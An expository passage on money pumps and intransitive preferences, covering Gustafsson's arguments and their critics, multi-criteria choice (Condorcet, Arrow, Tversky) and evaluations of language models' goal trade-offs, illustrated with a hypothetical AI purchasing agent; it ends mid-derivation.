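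In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a penny to get pineapple instead. They then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and end up with the original slice and one penny less. The person only has to be willing to pay for one of the three swaps. As Yudkowsky notes, the argument doesn't imply that any topping is better than another. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would have avoided the loss.

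The loss can also arise when goods are traded without money. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave four apples for each orange she got, but then traded away one orange for two apples and another for three, so no single exchange rate fits all her trades.

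### The money pump index

When a buyer's purchases conflict, we can calculate how much money a trader could have taken from the buyer by exploiting the conflict. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposes using this amount, as a share of the buyer's spending, to measure how serious the conflict is.

The agent that bought packs of boxes and rolls of tape spent \$5 in March and \$5 in April, and each time the other month's basket would have cost \$4. Suppose a trader starts with one March basket. In March, the trader sells it to the agent for \$5 and buys an April basket for \$4. In April, the trader sells the agent the April basket for \$5 and buys a March basket for \$4. The trader now has a March basket again and has gained \$2. The agent spent \$10, so the money pump index is 2/10, or 20%.

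In general, take a loop of $n$ purchases that violates GARP. If $x_k$ is the basket bought at prices $p_k$, and $x_{n+1}$ means $x_1$, the index is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \cdot (x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \cdot x_k}.$$

For March and April this is $\frac{(5-4)+(5-4)}{5+5}$.

Afriat's efficiency index also put the waste at 20%, but the two measures can differ widely. Afriat's index depends only on the purchase in a loop with the smallest percentage saving, while the money pump index adds up the savings on every purchase and divides by total spending. If the April basket had cost exactly \$5 in March, for example, Afriat's index would be 1, meaning no waste, but the money pump index would be 10%. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases with a much wider gap. In one version, the buyer spends 10 cents, 10 cents and \$1, and the next basket in the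 loop would have cost the same on the first two occasions but only 1 cent on the last. A trader could take 99 cents of the \$1.20 spent, more than 82%, but Afriat's index would still be 1.

Real shoppers do much better than that. Echenique and colleagues examined the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the typical index was about 6% of food spending, or \$12.80 in an average month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of this size, so the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Their test tends to reject too rarely, however, so this result is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. The trader in their analysis is also hypothetical, and nobody actually took this money from the households.

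The index takes a lot of computation to calculate because, with 26 purchases per household, there are about $4 \times 10^{25}$ possible loops. In a comment with the same title as the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the mean or median index over all of a buyer's violations is computationally hard, which makes it impractical for large datasets.

A successful pump may not prove that the person being pumped is incoherent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, describe a shopper who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost \$1, and two units of each when both cost \$2. In the first period, a trader could sell the shopper the small basket for \$2 while buying the large one for \$4, losing \$2. In the second, the trader could sell the large basket for \$8 while buying back the small one for \$4, gaining \$4. Yet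 the shopper may be sensible, since a utility function fits both purchases and the goods might be things people want more of during a festival. The pump works only because the trader accepts a loss in one period to make more in the other.

If the trader may not lose money in any round, a pump exists exactly when the purchases violate GARP. In the March and April example, the trader gains \$1 each time, so the purchases violate GARP. Lanier and colleagues also show that the most a trader can extract under this restriction is easy to compute with linear programming, a standard method. If the buyer's goal is total utility over all the periods and spending may not rise in any period, this maximum equals the smallest amount the buyer must have overspent, whichever well-behaved utility function we assume.

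### What the argument assumes

The broker's three trades show that an agent with a cycle can lose money. It takes more to show that the cycle is a fault in any agent, including one that never meets a broker. Gustafsson's version of the argument relies on these premises:

1. If the agent prefers one option to another, it prefers it by some margin, so there is something it would give up to get it.
2. Its preferences stay the same throughout.
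3. At each offer, it considers only the outcomes it can still reach.
4. It knows in advance which offers are coming.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
6. If a set of preferences forces an agent to do something irrational in any possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation.
7. The series of offers is possible.

The argument depends heavily on the sixth premise. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that it will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson replies that whether an agent is rational should not depend on lucky circumstances. This is reasonable if we want to judge the preferences themselves, but a company that wants to know how much its purchasing agent will cost next year has good reason to ask how likely the offers are.

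The fourth premise helps the agent. Gustafsson includes it because a trader who knows more than the agent might exploit it even if it is rational, as an insider can profit from an ordinary investor. But once the agent knows which trades are coming, the standard pump stops working.

### An agent that looks ahead

Suppose the agent knows that the broker will make exactly three offers at \$1 each and then leave. It can use backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there.

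- At the last offer, it would have B and \$98, and could have A and \$97. It prefers A by more than \$1, so it would accept.
- At the second offer, refusing would leave it with C and \$99. Accepting would lead, by way of the last offer, to A and \$97. It prefers C to A and would have more money as well, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, refusing leaves it with A and \$100, and accepting leads to C and \$99. It accepts.

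The agent pays \$1, gets C and stops. It prefers C to what it had, so nobody has cheated it.

The broker could respond by repeating any offer the agent turns down, up to three offers in all. Suppose for simplicity that only the trade from B back to A has a price. At the last offer, the agent would accept whatever swap was available. If it had already accepted C, accepting B next would lead it back to A at a price, while refusing would only delay the swap to B. It prefers A at that price to B, so it would accept. If it had refused C at the start, the two remaining offers would take it to B. Its first decision is therefore between A at a price and B. It chooses A, so it accepts all three trades and pays to return to where it started.

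The weak spot in this argument is its prediction about what happens after an initial refusal, because the agent could reach that situation only by making a mistake. An agent that has just made one mistake may have little reason to trust itself not to make another. If it expects further mistakes, it may predict different outcomes, and the pump can fail.

Gustafsson's upfront pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, avoids the problem by asking for the money at the start. The agent has A and \$100. The broker offers to go away for \$1. If the agent refuses, the broker will offer B in exchange for A, at no charge. If it refuses that too, the broker will offer C in exchange for A, also at no charge. Accepting any of these offers ends the series. The agent can again reason backwards:

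- At the last offer, it would swap A for C.
- At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later. It prefers B and would accept.
- At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A with \$99 and B with \$100. It prefers A by more than \$1, so it pays.

The agent ends up with A and \$99, although it could have had A and \$100 by refusing every offer. It pays the dollar to avoid offers it knows it would accept. Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the series, so the agent never has to rely on itself to choose well after a mistake. Suppose it could reach the last offer without a mistake. It would then take C, which would make its earlier refusal of B a mistake. So it can't refuse the second offer without making a mistake, and the same reasoning then rules out refusing the first. With more rounds, Gustafsson can make the agent pay over a million dollars,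 as long as its preferences stay the same when every option comes with a little more money.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a policy that prevents even this. The policy is, roughly, that an agent should avoid any step that could lead to an outcome it would never pick from the full list of possibilities. Nobody would pick A with \$99 from a list that includes A with \$100, so the agent refuses to pay, accepts B at the next offer, and loses no money.

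Gustafsson has another pump for such agents, which uses a lottery. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it an equal chance of a contract with A, B or C. The broker offers to go away for \$1. If the agent refuses, the broker will wait for the draw and then offer to replace the supplier drawn with one the agent prefers, for \$2: C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. If the agent's preferences are strong enough, it will accept in every case. Refusing therefore gives it an equal chance of each supplier, less \$2, while paying now gives it the same chances, less \$1. So it pays now, even though it could have kept the ticket for nothing. Ahmed's policy doesn't help, because the agent wouldn't pick either result from the full list.

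Ahmed also argues that his agents lose no money in the upfront pump, even if backward induction shows them to be irrational in it. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. It still matters for predicting what an AI agent will lose.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent can also avoid the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen developed the idea at length. In the upfront pump, a resolute agent turns down all three offers and keeps both A and its \$100.

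The difficulty is explaining why the agent would refuse the last offer, where it can have C for nothing and prefers C to A. Gustafsson distinguishes six explanations and rejects them all. The agent might simply act against its preference, but he considers that irrational, since the preference is supposed to reflect everything the agent cares about. Or it might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, but then it escapes by giving up the cycle, which the argument was meant to show it should do.

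The plan might instead make it impossible for the agent to accept. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, because they can always change their minds. If an agent really can bind itself, he says, this is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and adding a high enough cost would make it unattractive. This reply works less well for software. A company could program its agent never to change suppliers during a contract, so the agent would be bound without choosing or paying to be. The upfront pump would then be impossible for that agent, even though its preferences would still be cyclic.

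The remaining answers appeal to the agent's attitude to plans. The agent might have a separate desire to be steadfast, but Gustafsson says that this belongs among its ordinary preferences. It might instead have an ordinary preference for steadfastness, and so prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to C. Gustafsson replies that having once made a plan is no reason to follow it, and that paying attention to money already lost is the mistake of honouring sunk costs. How finely we may divide outcomes is a separate dispute. Finally, the agent might follow its plan only when it doesn't prefer to depart from it, but here it does prefer C, so it would abandon the plan.

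If preference is defined by behaviour, an agent that reliably keeps A when it could have C for free doesn't prefer C to A, at least while it is following a plan. It might still choose C over A when it has no plan, but then its choices would depend on whether it has a plan as well as on which suppliers are on offer. Resolute choice can protect the agent's money, but the company still doesn't learn which supplier is best.

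### Small payments and refusals

Gustafsson's first premise is that the agent will always give up something to get what it prefers. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* challenges this premise. The agent might be unwilling to pay \$1, or even a cent, for what it prefers. We could instead ask it to pay \$1 with some tiny probability, but there may be a limit to how small a probability anyone can physically produce. If the agent's preferences were too weak for it to accept even the smallest such probability, nobody could exploit its cycle.

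The post concedes that the point probably has no practical implications, since the agent would behave almost exactly like one that was indifferent between A, B and C. But it would choose A over B every time, and if trades were free it would go round the cycle as often as anyone liked. That is strange behaviour even if the agent loses nothing by it, and real trades usually take some time or energy. Gustafsson is also willing to fall back on lotteries, since the trader still risks nothing. His argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because paying even a penny for something you could have kept for free is enough.

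Another objection is that the agent can refuse to trade. Always keeping its current contract would protect it from the broker, but the first supplier to write would then always win, just as the last one did when the agent kept whichever offer it liked better. The agent could instead notice the pattern in its past trades and stop, which is Frederick Schick's solution as Piper describes it. It would then lose \$3 only once. To stop, though, it must either give up one of its preferences or act against one. Piper points out that acting on what it has learned takes the kind of resolve that McClennen describes.

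Some critics think the argument proves too much. Suppose an agent gets an endless series of offers, each adding a little to its money. It can keep its gains by refusing any offer, but if it accepts them all, it must give everything back and pay a fee. More money is always better, so even an agent with a perfect ranking seems bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead can't be required to accept every offer. If it would accept all the later offers, then accepting the first one leads to a loss, so it should refuse. He only sketches an account of what it should do instead.

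### Why is the loss bad?

There is a deeper objection, which grants that the agent ends up with A and \$97. Who says this is worse than A and \$100? The agent does, if we ask it to compare the two directly. But it also preferred each step that took it from one to the other. If we write out its preferences over contracts and money together, they are

$$(A, 97) \succ (B, 98) \succ (C, 99) \succ (A, 100) \succ (A, 97),$$

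where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The preference for more money is just one link in this longer cycle. The argument tells the agent to trust that link and give up one of the others, but the agent could equally trust the other three and conclude that losing \$3 was an improvement.

This seems to me the best objection to using the pump on its own as a proof, because the agent's preferences don't determine which link to trust. Gustafsson's fifth premise does, because it says that paying for what you could have kept is irrational. The premise is very plausible, since the two outcomes at that link are identical except that one leaves the agent with less money, while the other links require comparing different suppliers. But it is an additional premise, and someone who rejects it won't be persuaded by hearing how much they have lost.

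The objection matters less for an AI agent that buys on someone's behalf. The \$3 belongs to the company, which prefers to keep it, so the company can count this as a loss even if the agent doesn't.

### Philosophers who defend cycles

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that some cycles are correct, because "better than" is not transitive. Their best-known cases involve a spectrum of pains. A year of torture seems better than a hundred years of slightly less intense pain, which seems better than a vastly longer period of pain that is slightly milder still. Further steps like these eventually lead to a mild discomfort that lasts for an almost unimaginable time. Yet many people would say that the mild discomfort is better than the year of torture, which completes a cycle.

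A money pump can't refute this by itself. It may show that an agent who acts on each of these judgements in turn will lose money, but the judgements could still be true. Critics more often dispute one of the comparisons. For example, they doubt that anyone has reliable intuitions about a headache that lasts billions of years.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has smaller steps. Someone wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may move the dial up by one and receive \$10,000, but may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each time it seems sensible to take the money. At the top, the pain is so bad that the person would gladly return the whole fortune to be back at 0. The preferences form a cycle, and as in a money pump, following them one step at a time leaves the person worse off, here because of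 pain instead of lost money.

Quinn thought these preferences could be reasonable, and that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, which is a form of resolute choice. Gustafsson dismisses the case in one sentence, arguing that it depends on cyclic preferences, which the money pump shows to be irrational. That argument won't persuade anyone who takes the puzzle as evidence that such preferences can be reasonable.

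He gives a more useful reply with a related example about coffee. You can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but you can between one and three. You can therefore tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. In the same way, the self-torturer could compare neighbouring settings by how each feels next to a much lower one. If this comparison reveals a difference, it is no longer obvious that every step up the dial is worth taking.

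Even if these philosophers are right, their examples do little to justify the box-buying company's cycle. The examples depend on long spectrums or on differences too small to notice, but the company is choosing among only three suppliers and values each switch at a dollar.

### Would an AI agent know its future offers?

Gustafsson's full argument assumes agents know exactly what offers they will face. A purchasing agent that reads its emails as they arrive usually doesn't, so it may fall for the ordinary three-step pump. Its ignorance alone doesn't explain the loss, because an equally ignorant agent with coherent preferences would not trade in a circle at a loss. The ordinary pump needs both cyclic preferences and a lack of foresight.

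If the agent has foresight, the trader needs something like the upfront pump. That is hard to arrange, because the trader has to know the agent's preferences, announce the whole series of offers, and get the agent to believe the announcement. An agent that suspected the trader would never offer B or C would have no reason to pay. In most real situations, the agent has only some idea of what might come next, so neither pump describes them exactly.

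Software makes part of this easier for the trader. Anyone with access to the same program can privately offer it pairs of suppliers, find a cycle, and only then approach the company's copy. If the program starts each order without a record of earlier ones, it can't notice that it is repeating earlier choices. Experiments are needed to show whether current language models can be led around a cycle.

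Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will remove their own cycles is also open to doubt. A system's incentive to remove a cycle depends on how much it loses to the cycle and how hard the cycle is to fix, so a cycle that no one exploits may not be worth fixing. The system could also keep the cycle and protect its money by looking ahead or refusing to swap. Arbital claims, more cautiously, that if whatever process produced a very capable AI has already removed all the circular behaviour that people could detect, the AI will probably look coherent to us.

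### The loss as a symptom

Cyclic preferences are a fault even in an agent that never loses money. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent have the same cyclic preferences. One meets the broker and loses \$3. The other deals only with suppliers who send a single offer a year, and it loses nothing, but its manager still can't tell from its choices which supplier is best.

An agent can also waste far more than \$3 without having a cycle, for example by always choosing the most expensive supplier. The lost money is therefore better understood as a symptom. Gustafsson takes a similar view. He says that the target of the argument is the structure of the preferences, and that the exploitation is a sign of irrationality whatever the amount. A company could limit the loss by allowing its agent only one change of supplier a year, but the agent would be no better at choosing between A, B and C.

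## Several goals that trade off, and how they can produce a cycle

Mr. S., who wanted to swap each of his three possible professorships for another, cared about both rank and pay. Particular ways of combining goals produce cycles like his. Conflict between the goals isn't enough, because almost every decision involves conflicting goals and most decisions don't lead to cycles.

Suppose the company asks its purchasing agent to choose between three delivery plans. The agent scores each plan from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on speed, economy and safety.

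| Plan | Speed | Economy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Plan A is the fastest but most expensive, plan B is the cheapest but least safe, and plan C is the safest but slowest. Any plan the agent picks is therefore the worst of the three on cost, safety or speed.

### Fixed weights

One way to settle the matter is to give each goal a weight, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the results. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for economy and 0.2 for safety, plan A gets

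$$0.5\times 3 + 0.3\times 1 + 0.2\times 2 = 2.2.$$

B gets 2.1 and C gets 1.7, so the agent ranks the plans A, B, C. In choosing A over B, it gives up two points of economy to gain one point of speed and one of safety. The goals conflict, since no plan does best on all of them, but the agent's decisions are still coherent because these totals are a utility function.

Other weights give other rankings, and each of them is just as coherent.

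| Weights for speed, economy, safety | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | A, B, C |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | B, C, A |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | C, A, B |

A manager who prefers the second set of weights disagrees with the agent about how much each goal matters, but the agent isn't contradicting itself. Suitable weights can produce any of the six strict rankings of the plans.

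No weights can produce a cycle, though. If the weights add up to 1, A beats B exactly when economy's weight is below one third, B beats C exactly when safety's is, and C beats A exactly when speed's is. A cycle would require all three weights to be below one third, but then they would add up to less than 1.

An observer can use the same calculation to learn about an agent's weights from its choices. If an agent with fixed weights picks A over B and B over C, then economy and safety each count for less than a third of the total weight, so speed counts for more than a third.

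The agent doesn't have to use weights. It could multiply the three scores together, or give a plan zero if its safety score is below 2. As long as it gives each plan a number without looking at the other plans, and then takes the plan with the higher number, its choices can't form a cycle.

### Strict priority

An agent can also put one goal absolutely first. It might compare plans by speed, use economy only to break ties in speed, and use safety only to break any ties that remain. Theorists call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way. This one ranks the plans A, B, C. It is coherent, but few companies would want it, because no improvement in safety, however large, makes up for the slightest loss of speed.

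When all the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 3, reading each plan's scores as a single number gives this agent a utility function, with 312 for A, 231 for B and 123 for C. This is the same as giving the goals weights of 100, 10 and 1. On continuous scales there may be no utility function, as with the agent that compared suppliers by defect rate and then by price, but the preferences still don't form a cycle.

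A company that says "safety first" often means something milder, such as rejecting any plan that scores below 2 on safety and choosing the fastest of the rest. That rule prefers A to C and rejects B, and it is coherent too. (An agent may also have no exchange rate between two of its goals, which can leave a preference gap instead of a ranking.)

### Conflict and consistency among goals

The plans show conflict through an agent's choices, but some philosophers study the goals themselves. In *Properties of Goal Systems*, Rosencrantz (2008) gives formal accounts of consistency, conflict and coherence among goals, and argues that consistency and conflict depend on which alternatives the agent faces. For example, the company might want a plan that scores 3 on speed and 3 on economy. It can't have both if only A, B and C are on offer. If a new courier offers a plan that scores 3 on each, the conflict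 disappears, although the company's goals haven't changed.

For Rosencrantz, goals are coherent to the extent that they support one another, which the paper interprets in terms of probability. This differs from the coherence of decisions, because an agent whose goals constantly conflict can still rank every plan without contradiction, as the purchasing agent does with its fixed weights.

Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, defines support and conflict in more practical terms. One goal supports another when achieving it makes the other easier to achieve, and two goals conflict when actions that serve one make the other harder to achieve. For example, closing a nuclear power plant might help a government create an ecologically sustainable society but make it harder to reduce unemployment. Edvardsson Björnberg concludes that it is not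 always irrational to have conflicting goals, but that they guide action poorly, especially when there is no clear principle for which should come first. Fixed weights and strict priority are two such principles.

Changing the goals can also remove conflict without helping anyone. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that goals rarely conflict if they are very vague or would be met anyway. If the company replaced its three goals with "arrange suitable deliveries", its list would no longer contain a conflict, but the agent would still have to choose between a fast plan and a cheap one.

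### Choosing whatever wins on most criteria

Choosing weights is difficult, so an agent might instead compare plans two at a time and choose the one that does better on more of the three criteria.

- A beats B on speed and safety.
- B beats C on speed and economy.
- C beats A on economy and safety.

An agent can end up with a preference cycle if it compares plans on speed, economy and safety and prefers whichever plan is better on at least two of the three. Suppose three plans rank A, B, C from best to worst on speed, B, C, A on economy, and C, A, B on safety. Each ranking is coherent, but the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of criteria.

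The mathematician Kenneth May applied this idea to individuals in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He combined evidence that people's preferences sometimes form cycles with a theory that predicts such cycles when people judge by many criteria. He took this to suggest that, in many economic situations, utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately.

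Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, thinks such a cycle need not be a mistake. The paper compares three universities by publications, teaching and external impact, with the same pattern of rankings as the delivery plans. Nurmi argues that there is no general reason to expect the first university to beat the third, because the grounds for preferring the first to the second may differ from the grounds for preferring the second to the third.

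This explains how a thoughtful person could arrive at a cycle. But counting the criteria that favor each plan ignores the size of each difference. A is one point better than B on speed and safety, but two points worse on economy. If the three goals matter equally and a point means the same on each, the agent should be indifferent between all three plans, since each has a total of 6. Nurmi has a stronger case when the agent knows only how each criterion ranks the options. Even then, the agent can't choose by counting when all three are available.

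A better way of counting won't solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to criteria. Suppose a rule can turn every possible set of the criteria's rankings of three or more options into an overall ranking. Suppose also that it ranks one option above another whenever every criterion does, and that it compares any two options using only how the criteria rank those two. Arrow showed that the overall ranking must then always match the same single criterion whenever that criterion ranks one option above another.

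That gives one goal strict priority, so for several goals to matter, the agent must drop one of Arrow's conditions or use more information than the rankings contain. Fixed weights use more information, because they take account of how much better one plan is than another.

### Ignoring small differences

People often treat a small difference as no difference. Suppose a courier offers basic, standard and deluxe delivery plans, with levels of 1, 2 and 3 respectively for both cost and quality. An agent wants low cost and high quality. When comparing two plans, it picks the cheaper one, but if the costs differ by less than 2, it treats them as equal and picks the plan with higher quality.

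- Standard against basic: the costs differ by 1, so the agent takes standard for its quality.
- Deluxe against standard: the costs differ by 1, so it takes deluxe.
- Deluxe against basic: the costs differ by 2, so it takes basic for its cost.

So the agent prefers deluxe to standard, standard to basic, and basic to deluxe. Its rule is close to strict priority, but the tolerance for small differences causes the cycle.

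In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise. If two applicants score within three points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one, and otherwise the one with the higher score. This is sensible for any one pair, but it can produce a cycle among three or more applicants. Another example is a car buyer who starts with a basic model at \$2,089. Power steering for \$78 seems worth it, then a radio for \$47, then power brakes for \$64. Eventually the car costs \$2,593, and the buyer realises that they would rather have the basic model than pay \$504 for all the extras.

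To test whether people choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed each gamble on a card, with the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so that small differences in the chance would be easy to overlook. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between the first and last gambles by the chance of winning.

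Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices already fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student picked the gamble with the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of the choices between the two gambles at the ends of the range. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant.

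One student explained almost exactly the rule of choosing the larger prize when the chances of winning are close and the better chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again kept only the students whose early choices fitted the rule, 15 in all, and gave them new sets of applicants with differences in ability chosen to suit each student's apparent threshold. None of the students noticed that their choices formed cycles, which happened in about 31% of the groups of three, compared with about 20% expected from chance variation around coherent preferences.

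Tversky selected the participants and built the options to produce cycles, so the experiments don't measure how common cycles are in everyday choices. Tversky also doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Comparing complicated options is hard, and a shortcut may work well enough unless someone has arranged the options to exploit it. Sellers may do this to a purchasing agent, since they decide which versions and extras to offer and in what order.

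### Why adding up differences can fail

Ignoring information isn't necessary for a cycle. Tversky studied a broader family of rules that compare two options one criterion at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. If $u_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on criterion $i$, the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0,$$

where the function $\phi_i$ says how much a difference on criterion $i$ counts. With fixed weights, a difference twice as large always counts twice as much, so $\phi_i$ is a straight line.

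Now suppose the purchasing agent thinks that large differences deserve extra attention, and counts a difference of 2 as 4. Compared with B, A gains 1 for speed, loses 4 for economy and gains 1 for safety. The total is −2, so the agent prefers B. By the same method, it prefers C to B and A to C. These preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction from the one that counting criteria gave. The cycle arises even though the agent used every score and each comparison looks reasonable.

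Tversky proved that, with three or more criteria and smooth, increasing functions $\phi_i$, the rule avoids cycles among all possible options only if every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, which makes the rule equivalent to using fixed weights. With two criteria, the functions may curve as long as they have the same shape apart from a change of unit. Even when the rule allows cycles, a particular set of options might contain none, so an agent could pass many tests before someone offered it three plans that form a cycle.

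### Weights that shift with context

An agent might apply weights properly every time but use different weights for different comparisons. Suppose it uses the first set of weights in the earlier table to compare A with B, the second set for B and C, and the third set for C and A. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2.2 to 2.1, which is a cycle. This could happen if it was asked to compare A with B on a busy day, B with C near the end of the budget year, and C with A after an accident.

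Choices can also look cyclic when each one follows a complete ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer place. From closest to farthest, the ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. The adviser therefore picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, and the student thinks this is irrational.

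The three sets of weights give these same three rankings for the delivery plans. If the agent used each set a third of the time, it would choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

There is a limit to what such a mixture can explain. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. So if an agent always follows some ranking, even a different one each time, the shares can't add up to more than 2:

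$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

The adviser's shares add up to exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast this with another adviser, whose shares are 90%, 90% and 30%. These add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can explain them, even though this adviser's majority choices contain no cycle. An agent's majority choices therefore don't reliably show whether a mixture of rankings can explain its behavior.

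This makes Tversky's results harder to interpret, because they rested on majority choices. His statistical test was also faulty. A corrected analysis in 1985 found only one student with a significant cycle among majority choices, and Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that more accurate methods find three. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people follow a mixture of rankings, which they consider a more stringent test because it allows a smaller range of choice shares. Of 107 datasets that pooled many participants, only four significantly contradicted the mixture hypothesis, about as many as would be expected by chance.

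A minority still seem to have truly cyclic preferences. Ranyard and colleagues describe other analyses that found strong evidence that no mixture of rankings explains the choices of three of the original eight students, or of about a quarter of the participants in four later studies. It is less clear how these people choose. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of the rule that ignores small differences. Ranyard and colleagues found that a rule that weighs all the differences against each other explained the choices of about a fifth of participants better than a rule with a threshold.

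Designers may not always want to keep an agent's weights from shifting. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues that artificial agents should have many competing goals and switch between them in response to cues, as a person does when a phone chime makes them stop writing. On this view, switching keeps an agent responsive and prevents it from pursuing one goal to excess, and a badly specified goal does less damage when others compete with it. These are real advantages, but an agent built this way could easily choose A over B, B over C and C over A as its circumstances changed. The company should want this if the circumstances change what it needs, but not if the agent is reacting to the wording of an email.

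### How steadily language models trade off goals

Economists have begun to measure whether language models keep to a stable trade-off. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) built "litmus tests," in which a model faces conflicting goals and no answer is simply correct. One test sets patience against impatience. In another, the model assigns tasks to workers, and the most efficient assignment may not be the most equal. In a third, the model can compete on price in a market or collude.

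Each test produces three scores. The litmus score measures how much the model favors one goal over the other. The reliability score measures how consistent its choices are, so that a tester can distinguish a real tendency from noise. The competency score measures how well the model does when it has only one goal in the same or a similar task. If a model can't find an efficient assignment when efficiency is its only goal, its choice of an equal one is weak evidence about its values.

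Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The newer models generally scored higher on both competency and reliability, and the great majority of the recent ones scored high on both. In the patience test, 36 variations of the prompt made little difference to the litmus score. Models that leaned towards equality in the task-assignment test tended to show more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two separate evaluations, which suggests that the scores measure something more general than behaviour in one artificial task.

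This is encouraging evidence that recent models don't randomly change how much weight they give each goal. But each test involves only one pair of goals, so a model with high scores might still combine three goals in a way that produces cycles. Measuring cycles directly requires a different experimental design.

### Goals that fade at different rates

Time can change an agent's weights even when nothing else does. Most agents value a benefit less the later it arrives, and the discount factor measures how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a benefit tomorrow is worth 90% as much as the same benefit today.

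*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gives the two goals equal weight and adds their values.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
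| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Today, the agent values work tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and play tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it prefers to work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, work is worth 0.3 and play is worth 0.5, so the agent changes its mind, plays again, and plans to start work the day after. It does this every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

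A broker could profit from the reversal, because the agent would pay a little today to book tomorrow as a working day and then pay tomorrow to cancel the booking.

Choosing better weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Pitis assumes that each goal, and the agent's overall preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the agent is indifferent whenever all its goals are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of the goals' values, plus a constant. Pitis adds the requirement that the agent should want the same thing for tomorrow as it will want when tomorrow comes. Moving ahead one day multiplies each goal's value by its own discount factor, $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$, but multiplies the overall value by a single factor $\gamma$. To keep the preferences the same, we would need

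$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma.$$

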